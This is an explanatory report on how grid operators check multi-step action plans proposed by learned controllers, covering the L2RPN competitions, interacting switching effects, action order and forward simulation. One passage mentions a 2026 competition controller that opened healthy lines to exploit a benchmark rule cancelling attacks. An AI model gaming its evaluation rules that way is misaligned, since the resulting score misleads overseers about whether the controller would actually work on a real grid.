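# Human checking of action sequences proposed by learned controllers in power grids and other critical infrastructure

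## What operators do and what a learned controller proposes

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the towns and factories that use it. Operators run it from a control room staffed around the clock. They watch the power flowing on each line, and when a line is heading for an overload, they change the grid's connections or tell power stations to change their output. Since 2019, researchers and grid companies have been training programs, called learned controllers, to work out such changes. Unlike older software, which follows rules that engineers wrote, a learned controller gets its rule for choosing actions from training, usually in a simulator. It can propose several changes that work only in combination. The grid companies involved want an operator to approve each proposal before anyone acts on it, so the operator has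 to check a plan that he or she did not make.

### The grid and its limits

Power lines meet at substations. Each line, generator and load (the combined demand of a town, for example) at a substation connects to one of several thick metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to the next. For example, a substation might have an upper and a lower busbar, with a generator G and three lines, L1, L2 and L3, connected to them. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. While the coupler is closed, the two busbars form a single electrical point, and the generator's power can flow along all three lines. If operators move G and L3 to the lower busbar, leave L1 and L2 on the upper one, and open the coupler, the generator's power can leave only along L3. Flows on nearby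 lines then change, even though no power station has changed its output.

Operators need such detours because nobody can direct electricity from a particular power station to a particular town. Power divides among the available paths according to their resistance, as Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), and operators cannot change the resistance of a line while it is running. But they can change which paths exist by switching connections at a substation or by opening or closing a line. Such a change is called a topology action.

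Operators usually have to act because a line is getting too hot. Current heats the line, and the heating grows with the square of the current. The metal expands, the line sags, and in the worst case electricity jumps from it to the ground. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Each line therefore has a thermal limit. Line loading, ρ, is the flow on the line divided by that limit. When engineers measure the flow as a current I, ρ = |I| / I_max. A line with ρ above 1 is overloaded.

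Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 240 megawatts from a power station to a town. Each carries 80 megawatts, a loading of 0.8. If lightning takes out one line, the other two must carry the full 240 megawatts, and their loading rises to 1.2. Protective equipment disconnects a line that stays overloaded for too long, because losing the line is better than letting it sag. The last line then carries 2.4 times its limit, and when it trips too, the town loses power. Engineers call this chain of failures a cascade. In a real grid, the lines form a mesh, so the displaced power also takes longer routes and may overload those, which can spread the cascade far from the first failure.

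N-1 security is the standard guard against it, and requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. With all three in service, the lines above fail this test at 240 megawatts but pass it at 200, where their loading is only 0.67. Operators therefore spend much of their effort on overloads that have not happened and may never happen.

Besides limiting line loading, operators have to keep voltage within roughly ten per cent of its nominal value and match generation to consumption at every moment, which keeps the frequency close to 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Training simulators mostly handle voltage and balance automatically and leave the controller to deal with overloads.

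### The operator's work

Kelly and colleagues list operators' remedies for an overload from cheapest to most expensive: switching lines in or out, splitting or coupling busbars, redispatching power stations and, as a last resort, cutting customers off. Redispatch costs money because the grid company overrides what the electricity market has settled. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), which uses data from European grid companies, follows the same order, with switching first and redispatch for any remaining congestion.

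Switching costs little, but operators still weigh its drawbacks. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), a study with the Dutch grid company TenneT, mentions wear on the switches and a small risk of equipment failure or human error each time. Operators also like to stay in, or return to, the reference topology, the grid's normal configuration, which at TenneT means all couplers closed. They have good reasons to be cautious. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Germany a long-proven default configuration is the main way of respecting limits that congestion software does not calculate, such as short-circuit currents and the procedure for restarting the grid after a blackout. Anyone who departs from the default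 has to validate all of that again. German grid companies still choose most topology actions by expert knowledge.

Each evening, operators at TenneT use the next day's forecasts to assess whether currents and voltages will stay within limits, as Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) likewise reports that operators foresee most congestion and deal with it in advance. During the day, they work in a shorter cycle, with forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues, all at the French grid company RTE, describes highly trained engineers who use their experience to explore solutions largely by hand, then test their choice in a simulation tool. An operator can need months to learn an unfamiliar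 part of the system.

Operators control most lines and substations remotely and send instructions to power stations, but some elements have no remote control, and Gardner and colleagues list staff availability as one of the constraints on a switching plan. Switching a line is quick, whereas starting a power station can take hours, so a plan that needs both has to begin with the power station, possibly before operators can foresee the overload.

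Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, divide an operator's decision into perceiving the situation, understanding it, exploring possible actions and carrying one out. A learned controller takes over much of the exploring. Operators who try remedies by hand learn which ones fail and roughly why, but when they receive a finished proposal, they lack that knowledge unless somebody supplies it.

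### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step t, the program receives a description of the grid, the state s_t (flows, generation, demand, connections), and returns an action a_t. The simulator calculates what happens next and returns a reward r_t, a number that is high when things go well. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to maximize the expected sum of rewards, Σ γ^t r_t, where the factor γ, typically just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. In nearly all recent work the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers. It returns an action, or a ranking of actions, without an explanation. The reward may not explain the action either, since for the winning entry in a 2020 competition it was just the time the grid survived.

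Controllers cannot learn by trial and error on a live grid, so RTE published Grid2Op, an open-source simulator in which a controller runs an artificial grid in five-minute steps. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes its rules. Each substation has two busbars by default. A controller may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. Lines that stay overloaded disconnect, and the run ends when a load or generator loses its connection to the grid. In the version that Krame Kadurha and colleagues use, a line disconnects after more than three overloaded steps in a row, or immediately if its loading exceeds twice its limit. The controller may also simulate an action before taking it.

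Grid2Op is the platform for Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that RTE started. The organisers wanted to find out how much unused flexibility topology actions offered, and to give machine-learning researchers a benchmark that required no knowledge of the power industry. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), the contests ran yearly from 2019 to 2023. The first used a network of 14 substations and allowed only switching. Later editions used up to 118 substations and added redispatch, storage and an opponent that disconnects heavily loaded lines. In 2021, controllers also had to raise an alarm when they needed an operator's help. AI4REALNET, a European research project, announced in *AI Competitions* that it planned contests for 2026 in power grids, railways and air traffic management.

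Researchers have some grounds for treating power grids, railways and air traffic control together. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) found that decisions in all three fields are similar, with many possible actions, conflicting goals and little time. But railways and air traffic resembled each other most, so an experiment with air traffic controllers is only indirect evidence about grid operators.

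Two features of the competitions affect what an operator would have to check. First, very few entries rely on a neural network alone. Most do nothing until some line's loading passes a threshold, then simulate the few actions that the neural network ranks highest and take the best. A proposal that reaches an operator has therefore usually passed one test already, but that test looks only a short way ahead. Second, the basic rules only require the grid to survive as it stands. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that real grid companies hold themselves to N-1 security, which is stricter. The simulated opponent pushes controllers towards that standard, but a high score does not establish that any particular plan meets it.

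### From one action to a day's plan

Krame Kadurha and colleagues write a single action as a tuple, a = (β, y, ΔP, c, s). Their controller is not learned, but the notation fits learned controllers equally well. The example below uses invented values for the earlier substation with G and the three lines.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β | the busbar for each element at a substation (0 = first, 1 = second) | (G, L1, L2, L3) = (1, 0, 0, 1) |
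| y | whether each line is in service (1) or open (0) | 0 for line L7, no change elsewhere |
| ΔP | redispatch of each controllable power station | +40 MW at station A, −20 MW at station B |
| c | curtailment, the renewable output that the grid gives up | 10 MW at a wind farm |
| s | storage, positive when charging | 10 MW into a battery |

The megawatt changes must sum to zero, as they do here (40 − 20 − 10 − 10 = 0). Formally this is one action, but an operator sees a split substation, an open line, two instructions to power stations, one to a wind farm and one to a battery. Possibly none of these makes sense without the others.

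All the changes within a step are simultaneous. Grid2Op can add two actions together in one step, and the benchmark of Krame Kadurha and colleagues has three regions and allows a controller to reconfigure one substation and switch one line in each region per step. A control room has no exact counterpart, because switches operate in some order and the grid passes through intermediate configurations. Gardner and colleagues list the switching sequence among the constraints that optimisation programs do not yet handle directly.

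A controller can also spread its changes over successive steps, for instance by splitting one substation now and a second ten minutes later. The operator can then pause between steps to check the grid. But the controller chose the later action for an expected state of the grid, and demand or wind may have changed by the time that action is due.

Plans for the next day cover much longer periods. For Groeneveld and colleagues, such a plan is a list of 24 topologies, (g_0, g_1, …, g_23), one for each hour. They judge it by four quantities, all of which should be small: the worst N-1 loading (the highest loading of any line in any hour after the loss of any single element they consider), the number of hours at which the topology changes, the number of hours away from the reference topology, and the greatest topological depth. For example, a plan that opens one coupler at nine in the morning and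 closes it at four in the afternoon has two changes, seven hours away from the reference and a depth of 1. The number of changes can make a plan look simpler than it is, because an hour in which operators reconfigure three substations counts as only one change.

### Three questions for an audit

An audit is a check of a plan, either before execution or afterwards from records. It can be designed to answer three different questions.

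To know what the plan will do, operators need to predict the power flows after each step. Forward simulation can predict them by computing the grid states that the plan would produce, but its accuracy depends on the forecasts and the grid model it uses.

To judge whether a plan is safe, the auditor compares the predicted states with a standard, which the auditor must specify. A plan that leaves every line at 0.9 of its limit passes if the standard covers only the grid as it stands, but fails N-1 security if losing one line would push another above its limit. Operators also consider more than line loading when they decide whether a plan is acceptable. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators proposed topologies, asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why not, and turned the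 answers into a list of operational constraints.

To understand why a controller proposed one plan rather than another, an operator needs to compare the plan with alternatives and know something about what the controller was built or trained to achieve. Predictions about the plan alone can't explain the choice, and the explanation can lead an operator to reject a plan whose predicted flows seemed to support approval. For example, one controller in the 2026 competition opened healthy lines because a rule of the benchmark cancels attacks in any region where a vulnerable line is already out of service. The resulting flows may look acceptable, but that reason for opening the lines would not apply on a real grid.

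### Two meanings of depth

Researchers use "depth" in two senses that are easy to confuse. One is topological depth, which measures how far a configuration is from the normal one. Groeneveld and colleagues define it as the number of busbars in the current topology minus the number in the reference topology, so each coupler that operators open to split a busbar adds one. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), by the organisers of the first L2RPN contest, uses "depth" in a similar sense when it plots the depth of each agent's actions over time, with 0 for the reference topology.

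Combined-action depth is the number of actions that a person must consider together to judge their effect. It describes a plan, while topological depth describes a state of the grid, and either can change without the other. Opening four lines that relieve an overload only as a group gives a combined-action depth of 4 but a topological depth of 0, because it adds no busbar. Three couplers left open for weeks in distant parts of the grid, each for its own local reason, give a topological depth of 3, but an operator can examine them one at a time.

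The work of checking grows mainly with actions that combine changes at several substations. In a part of the Dutch grid with seven controllable substations, Viebahn and colleagues counted in 2022 about 200 ways to reconfigure one substation, some 15,000 ways to reconfigure two, and around 600,000 ways to reconfigure three. At one second per calculation, the three-substation changes alone would take about a week.

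Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) remarked in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that a combined-action depth above 3 is hard for operators to study. They based this on experience and reported no experiment. TenneT's planning tool GridOptions also happens to have a depth limit of three, but its depth is the number of open couplers, so a plan can stay within the limit and still require an operator to weigh five changes at once.

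## Why a combined plan is harder to check than its parts

### A December week in the 2020 contest

In the 2020 round of L2RPN, one controller produced a plan that the organisers thought operators would find hard to follow. In the track with a simulated opponent, controllers ran a region of a standard 118-substation test grid for 24 separate weeks, two from each month. A controller scored 0 if it did no better than taking no action and 80 if it survived every week. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with 59 points, 12 ahead of the runner-up. Marot and colleagues then examined a week in December in which Baidu's controller had outlasted the others.

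At six in the morning on 11 December, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line that supplied much of the demand in one corner of the region. The power moved to smaller lines, some of which overloaded while others had little spare capacity. Demand kept rising until ten o'clock. In those four hours, Baidu's controller took 20 actions across seven substations, some in combined sequences of three to five, and was the only controller to survive the attack. It failed a little later after another outage, which the organisers thought a person could most probably have handled.

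Twenty actions in four hours is one every 12 minutes on average. An operator who had to approve each one would have had about that long to understand it, or about five minutes when actions came in consecutive steps of the simulator.

Marot and colleagues called some of these sequences super-human because they exceeded a combined-action depth of 3, above which operators find plans hard to study. That threshold is an expert judgement, not a measurement, but it is credible because several of the organisers worked for grid companies. Their view that a person could have handled the last outage is also a judgement. Elsewhere, though, they list the same week as one of two that looked nearly impossible without remedies the contest did not offer, such as voltage control or cutting customers off.

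### Most sequences were short

The December morning was unusual. Marot and colleagues also counted how often the three best controllers in this track reconfigured substations over all 24 weeks. They also counted how many reconfigurations the controllers made in consecutive steps before going back to doing nothing.

| Team | Reconfigurations | Substations used | Sequences with only one action | Longest sequence |
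|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 299 | 18 | more than 70% | 6 |
| Huawei | 173 | 20 | more than 80% | 5 |
| State Grid of China | 296 | 16 | more than 70% | 15 |

An operator working with any of these controllers would therefore mostly have seen single actions. Baidu's controller used sequences of two or three actions more often than the others did, in over 20% of cases. The longest sequence, from the State Grid controller, had 15 reconfigurations and would have lasted 70 minutes from the first action to the last. That controller's long sequences involved at most seven substations, so this one must have changed some substations more than once. Marot and colleagues suggested that operators might prefer Baidu's mid-sized sequences, but they did not ask any operators.

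The length of a sequence is only a rough guide to combined-action depth, since consecutive actions may deal with unrelated problems. An action at six o'clock may also make sense only because of another at seven, but someone counting consecutive steps would record them as two single actions.

### Effects that do not add up

Checking each action separately fails when one action changes the effect of another. The three identical lines from the earlier cascade example, A, B and C, again carry 240 MW from a power station to a town, but each now has a limit of 130 MW. The proposed plan is to open A and B.

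| Open lines | Flow on A | Flow on B | Flow on C | Highest loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW | 0.62 |
| A | 0 | 120 MW | 120 MW | 0.92 |
| B | 120 MW | 0 | 120 MW | 0.92 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 240 MW | 1.85 |

An operator who tests the two actions separately on the present grid finds each one safe, but together they would put 240 MW on a line that can carry 130 MW.

Adding the two effects also gives the wrong answer. Opening A alone adds 40 MW to C, and so does opening B alone, so adding them gives 80 + 40 + 40 = 160 MW on C. The true figure is 240 MW. With a limit of 130 MW, the operator would still notice an overload. But with a limit of 170 MW, the operator would calculate a loading of 0.94 and approve a plan that takes it to 1.41. The error arises because the first action changes the conditions for the second. Once A is open, B carries 120 MW instead of 80,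 and opening B then sends all of that power to C instead of splitting it between two lines.

Redispatch is easier to take apart. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use for power flows, the effects of several changes in generation do add up, as long as the topology stays the same. Engineers have relied on this rule, the superposition theorem, for about a century. It stops working as soon as somebody switches a line. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition theorem for flexible grids*, extended it to switching by giving each action a weight. For two actions,

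F_AB = αF₀ + β_A F_A + β_B F_B, with α = 1 − β_A − β_B.

Here F₀ is the set of flows before any action, F_A and F_B are the flows after each action alone, and F_AB is the set of flows after both. The weights come from a system of equations with one equation per action. In the example, opening either line raises the flow on the other by half its original value, which gives

β_A − 0.5β_B = 1 and −0.5β_A + β_B = 1.

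The solution is β_A = β_B = 2, so α = −3. For line C, the formula gives −3 × 80 + 2 × 120 + 2 × 120 = 240 MW, which is correct. Simple addition is the same as setting β_A = β_B = 1 and α = −1.

The method also covers closing lines and splitting or joining busbars, provided the grid stays connected. On grids of realistic size, it was more than ten times faster than the fastest conventional programs. But an operator cannot read the weights off a diagram. Operators also cannot simply memorise the weights, because they depend on how power is flowing at the time.

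A plan that mixes switching with redispatch poses the same difficulty. If the power station in the example reduces its output by 30 MW and another source near the town makes up the difference, each of the three lines carries 10 MW less. After A and B open, the same change reduces the flow on line C by 30 MW. An operator who relied on experience of what a redispatch usually achieves would underestimate the effect by a factor of three.

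### Order and timing

Now suppose line C is out of service, so A and B carry 120 MW each. The plan is to close C and open A. If C closes first, each line carries 80 MW, and when A opens, B and C carry 120 MW each. In this order, no line exceeds its limit. If A opens first, B carries all 240 MW until C closes.

The two orders lead to the same final grid, so a check of the final state would pass both. But in the wrong order, the first action would leave line B at 185% of its limit. In the simulator settings used in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023), a line disconnects at once if its current exceeds 150% of the limit, so the town would lose power before the second action.

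Checking each action separately can also make an operator too cautious. Opening A looks dangerous on the present grid and becomes safe only after C has closed, so an operator who considered it alone would be right to refuse it.

Grid2Op's limit of one substation per step avoids some of these problems. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) explains that simultaneous changes could interact unpredictably and make the grid unstable. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, by the organisers of the first contest, gives the more practical reason that people and equipment can carry out only so many actions in a given time. Under this limit, actions taken at different steps still affect one another.

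Approving the first action can also limit what the operator can do next. De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that each action affects which actions are available later. In the simulator that Manczak and colleagues used, a controller had to wait 15 minutes before changing the same substation again. Under such a rule, an operator who approved the first action and then disliked the second could not immediately undo the first, and would have to find another way forward from a configuration that made sense only as an intermediate step.

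The purpose of an action may also become clear only later. Manczak and colleagues tested a "greedy" program, which simulates every available action and takes the one that most reduces the highest line loading in the next five minutes. On a grid with 14 substations, it completed 177 of 200 four-week test scenarios without random outages. When two random outages a day each disconnected a line for four hours, it completed none, while the best learned controller completed 68. Manczak and colleagues concluded that the harder setting required looking further ahead.

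An operator who judges each proposed action by its effect over the next few minutes applies the same test as the greedy program, and may reject an action that prepares the grid for something later. But the operator cannot assume that a puzzling action has a good long-term reason, because even the best controller failed in 132 of the 200 scenarios with outages.

### Counting the possibilities

The amount an operator has to check depends on whether they want to know if a plan is safe or if it is a good choice.

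In the 2020 contest, controllers could choose from more than 70,000 discrete actions, and every leading team cut this to a library of at most 1,000. A library of 1,000 single actions contains 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 sets of three and about 8.25 trillion sets of five. Some of these sets are impossible because they include two different configurations of the same substation, but far too many remain for a person to survey. A computer that tested a thousand sets a second would need about 46 hours for the sets of three, even if it ignored the order of the actions.

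The number of possible topologies depends heavily on which single actions the library includes. De Mol and colleagues counted 178 actions on the grid with 14 substations, after leaving out mirror-image duplicates, which combine into about 390 billion topologies. They then excluded configurations in which a busbar has only one power line, since losing that line would cut off whatever else is connected there. This left 73 actions and about 330,000 topologies, less than a millionth of the earlier number. They call the smaller set N-1 secure, but they mean only that losing a line does not cut off a load or generator, and the remaining lines could still overload.

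Checking one given plan is much easier than checking every possible order of its actions. Five actions can take place in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. At any moment, each action has either happened or not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states, including the starting point and the finished plan. A plan with a fixed order passes through only five new states, one after each action, so a computer can test only those five.

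Checking N-1 security as well adds only moderately to the computation. The region in the 2020 contest had 59 lines, according to *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023). Testing each of the five states with all lines in service, and then with each line out in turn, takes 5 × 60 = 300 calculations. These take five minutes at one second each, and much less with faster programs, so the number of actions does not prevent forward simulation.

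To check whether a different order of the five actions would be safer, an operator needs the flows in all 32 states that the actions can produce. If demand stays constant, these states cover all 120 orders, because every order passes only through states in this set. The same calculations can help measure combined-action depth. An action is not part of the combination if the plan works equally well without it. But if leaving out any one of the five causes an overload, the operator has to consider all five together.

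Finding out whether another plan would have been better requires searching an enormous set of alternatives, and the controller may not have searched much of it. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, the standard version of a recent controller runs at most 250 simulations before each decision, choosing from 203 actions. Three decisions in a row allow more than 8 million sequences. Such a limited search can find a plan that works, but it cannot show that no simpler plan would have worked as well. An operator may want that reassurance before approving five changes instead of one.

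### Do later controllers combine more actions?

Studies published since around the 2020 contest show no clear trend towards longer or shorter sequences. They use different grids and count different things, and none measures combined-action depth directly.

Simple problems need few actions. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) trained a controller on the grid with 14 substations. Of 965 simulated runs, 342 involved one topology change and 601 involved two, usually one at each of the same two substations. Only two runs involved four. These totals cover whole runs, so they do not show whether the changes came close together, but with so few changes, few complicated combinations are possible.

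Manczak and colleagues ran five learned controllers on the same small grid, with and without random outages. They measured topological depth as the number of substations away from their normal configuration, which equals the number of extra busbars when each substation has two. The controllers' average depth ranged from 2.4 to 4.4 without outages and from about 4 to 4.8 with them. Sequences were also longer with outages. For the four controllers with figures for both settings, the average length ranged from 2 to 3.2 actions without outages and from 2.3 to 3.5 with them. The fifth averaged 4.4 actions with outages.

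These averages are not comparable with the 2020 figures, because Manczak and colleagues counted only sequences of at least two actions, whereas most sequences in the 2020 analysis contained one. A controller that nearly always acts once and then stops could therefore have an average length of 3 by their measure. Comparing their own two settings is more informative, and suggests that combined actions become more common when lines fail unexpectedly, which is also when an operator is likely to have least time to check them.

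Operators might be able to do some of the checking in advance. Under outages, the best controller in that study used 404 different sequences, each appearing about six times on average. The counts varied greatly, so a few sequences must have appeared far more often. Operators could study these common sequences and recognise them later, although Manczak and colleagues did not test this with operators.

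Lehna and colleagues returned to the larger grid from the 2020 contest. In one July week, their learned controller and two rule-based ones never moved more than three substations away from the original topology. But July was among the easier months for these controllers and winter was the hardest, so that week is weak evidence about a morning like the one in December. They also found that returning to the original topology when the grid was calm improved performance. Adding that rule to one rule-based controller raised its average score from 41.9 to 48.9. Operators' preference for the original topology therefore need not conflict with good control, although each return is another action for somebody to check.

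Topological depth can also be low because a controller failed before it could move further from the normal configuration. Van der Sar and colleagues tested learned controllers against an opponent on the small grid and found average maximum depths between 3.2 and 4.4. None of those controllers completed a run, and they survived only about 5% of the time steps, so early failure may explain the low depths. Manczak and colleagues say it probably also explains why their greedy program's average depth fell from 5.8 to 3.4 when they introduced outages.

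How often a controller acts may depend more on what the grid company asks it to do than on when it was built. After the first contest, the organisers calculated a near-optimal series of actions for each test scenario, with full knowledge of what would happen. The scoring rewarded spare capacity on the lines at every moment, and the near-optimal series contained an action every two or three steps, or about every 10 to 15 minutes. The contestants' controllers mostly acted much less often, because their main aim was to avoid failure. A company that asked a controller to keep improving the flows, rather than act only when a line was close to its limit, could expect far more proposals to check.

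Future controllers may also make long sequences look simple. *Learning to Run Power Networks* proposes letting a controller treat a complex series of switching changes as a single abstract action. This could make the controller's search easier, but an operator who saw one item on the screen would still have to check every change inside it.

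## Checking a plan by simulating it

A computer can follow a sequence of switching changes too complex for a person to trace on a diagram. Forward simulation can therefore show what a plan will do and, once someone has set the limits, provide much of the evidence on whether it is safe. It helps far less in explaining why the controller chose the plan, as the case of the 2026 controller that opened healthy lines illustrates.

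### A check from start to finish

The simulation starts from the present state of the grid. The control room receives measurements from thousands of points, but some measurements are late or wrong, so a program called a state estimator finds the voltages and flows that best fit them. The simulation also needs forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output for the time of each action.

The program applies the first action to a model of the grid and computes the flow on every line. To test N-1 security, it repeats the calculation for each single-component outage on its list, and it compares all the results with the limits. It then applies the second action with the first still in place, using the forecast for that later time, and repeats the checks.

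The table shows what such a check might produce for an invented plan with three actions.

| Time | Action | Highest loading, everything in service | Highest loading after the worst single outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | None yet | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| 14:00 | Station A up 40 MW, station B down 40 MW | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| 14:10 | Split a substation | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| 14:20 | Open a line | 0.81 | 0.96 |

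The grid fails N-1 security at the start and meets it at the end, but in the ten minutes after the substation splits, the worst outage would cause a heavier overload than in the ten minutes before, even though the loading with everything in service has fallen. An operator who looked only at the first and last rows would miss this and approve the plan. The program can supply the figure of 1.09, but somebody still has to decide whether ten minutes at that level is acceptable, and the answer might be different with a thunderstorm nearby. The last row also uses a forecast that will be 25 minutes old when the line opens, so the operator has good reason to repeat the calculation before that step.

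### Exact and approximate flows

In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at each busbar rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Engineers describe it with a magnitude V and an angle θ, which measures how far that busbar is ahead of or behind the others in the cycle. Active power, which does useful work, flows mainly from busbars that are ahead to busbars that are behind. Reactive power moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. It delivers no net energy, but it takes up line capacity and strongly affects voltage.

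An AC power flow calculation looks for the magnitudes and angles at which power balances at every busbar i:

P_i = V_i Σ_j V_j (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij)

Q_i = V_i Σ_j V_j (G_ij sin θ_ij − B_ij cos θ_ij)

P_i and Q_i are the active and reactive power entering the grid at busbar i, θ_ij is the difference in angle between busbars i and j, and G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines. The unknowns are multiplied together and appear inside sines and cosines, so no formula gives the answer directly. The computer starts with a guess, calculates how far the power is from balancing, and corrects the guess until the error is negligible. If it finds no solution, the proposed state may be impossible on a real grid, or the first guess may only have been poor.

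A faster method assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value and the angles are small, and it ignores losses and reactive power. The flow from i to j is then f_ij = (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij, where x_ij is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Engineers call this the DC approximation because the equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit.

NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by the company that operates Britain's grid, reports that the AC calculation is 18 times slower than the DC one for a network of Britain's size. DC results are usually within 1–2% of the AC ones, but errors can reach about 25%. If the true flow were 25% above the estimate, a line with a predicted loading of 0.85 would be at 1.06. Many programs therefore search with the DC method and check the best results with the AC one. This guards against approving a bad plan because of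 the approximation, but it doesn't recover good plans that the DC search wrongly rejected.

The DC method also makes it possible to predict changes in flow without solving the whole grid again. The power-transfer distribution factor, Φ_ℓ,i, is the change in flow on line ℓ when one extra megawatt enters at busbar i and leaves at a fixed reference busbar. From these factors, engineers calculate what happens when a line e, running from busbar i to busbar j, goes out of service:

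L_ℓ,e = (Φ_ℓ,i − Φ_ℓ,j) / (1 − (Φ_e,i − Φ_e,j))

new flow on ℓ = f_ℓ + L_ℓ,e × f_e

L_ℓ,e is the line-outage distribution factor, the share of line e's flow that moves to line ℓ when e is disconnected. Suppose that of every megawatt sent from i to j, 0.6 MW travels along e and 0.1 MW along a route that includes ℓ. Then 0.4 MW takes routes other than e, and ℓ carries a quarter of that, so L_ℓ,e = 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. If e was carrying 200 MW and ℓ was carrying 90 MW, the flow on ℓ rises to 90 + 0.25 × 200 = 140 MW. If e is the only connection between two parts of the grid, all the power from i to j travels along e, so the denominator is zero and the factor is undefined.

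One table of these factors covers every single-line outage, which makes them useful for N-1 checks. But the table is valid for only one grid topology, so a program that keeps using it after a switching change will evaluate the next step of the plan incorrectly.

### What control rooms already check

Grid companies were simulating switching plans long before learned controllers existed. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes the usual practice. Planners test the next day's configurations, including combinations of lines that operators may switch during the day. If time allows, operators first try any unplanned change on an offline copy of the grid model, often called study mode. They also commonly wait between changes to see whether each one has worked and whether it has had side effects.

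Security programs test the grid's current state against a list of possible failures, typically every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. EPRI warns that several quick changes can move the grid away from the state last tested, leaving it at high risk without the operator's knowledge. If a controller changed the grid's configuration every five minutes and the security program ran every 15, two out of every three new configurations would go untested.

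Other safeguards apply to the switching itself. A second engineer commonly reads through the written switching programme before anyone carries it out. Mechanical or electronic locks, called interlocks, block dangerous operations such as opening an isolator (a switch that cannot safely interrupt a large current) while power is flowing through it. Interlocks protect people and equipment at one substation but do not respond to power flows elsewhere. The second engineer can consider those flows, but has the same trouble as the first in predicting the effect of a plan that combines several actions.

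These practices suit short, familiar plans. NESO, which interviewed nine grid companies, reports that operators correcting a problem by switching traditionally make one change, or in rare cases two, and that they have identified these changes beforehand. A new proposal with five changes is longer and less familiar. NESO also points out that an optimal set of changes has to be carried out in full, because the calculated benefit applies only to the complete set. Operators habitually pause after each change, but the optimisation program may never have assessed the intermediate configurations, which is a strong reason to simulate them as well as the final one.

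### A controller that chooses by simulation

In November 2026, Krame Kadurha and colleagues described a controller that chooses most of its actions by forward simulation. They entered it in the L2RPN AI4RealNet 2026 challenge, where controllers ran a test grid with 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators for one simulated week at a time. Their controller has no learned rule, but it produces combined actions like those of a learned controller and tests them much as a control room's software could.

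When the controller predicts a serious overload, it first assembles candidate actions. Some come from a library of 907 substation configurations that had relieved stressed grids in earlier simulations. It generates others at run time for substations near the overloaded lines, and uses the line-outage formula to find up to three lines that may be worth opening. It also adds changes in generation, storage and renewable output, some of which come from solving an optimisation problem. That problem starts from the observed AC flows and uses the sensitivity factors only to predict changes from them.

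The controller then simulates each candidate for two five-minute steps with the full AC calculation, assuming that it takes no further action. It gives each simulated state a cost:

Ψ = −Σ [1 − ρ]₊² + 200 Σ w [ρ − 1]₊²

The sums run over all lines, ρ is the loading of a line, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first part lowers the cost for spare capacity, and the second raises it for overloads. The weight w rises from 1 to 4 as an overloaded line gets closer to automatic disconnection. A line with a loading of 0.9 lowers the cost by 0.01, while one with a loading of 1.1 raises it by at least 2. The controller takes the higher cost of the two steps and adds small penalties for wasted renewable output and, when the grid is uncongested, for redispatch.

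Finally, the controller combines actions. It starts with the lowest-cost candidate, tries adding the best one from each of the other regions in turn, and then tries adding the best change in generation or storage. Each time, it simulates the whole combination and keeps the addition only if the cost falls. This avoids testing actions separately and assuming that their effects add up. But when no single candidate is better than doing nothing, the controller does not try pairs, so it can miss two changes that help only together.

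The controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had tried adding learned parts to earlier versions. A part that proposed candidate actions made no detectable difference, one that ranked them at best matched their hand-designed ranking, and one that chose actions without simulating them got worse with training. They note that these results apply to the models they tried, not to learned control in general.

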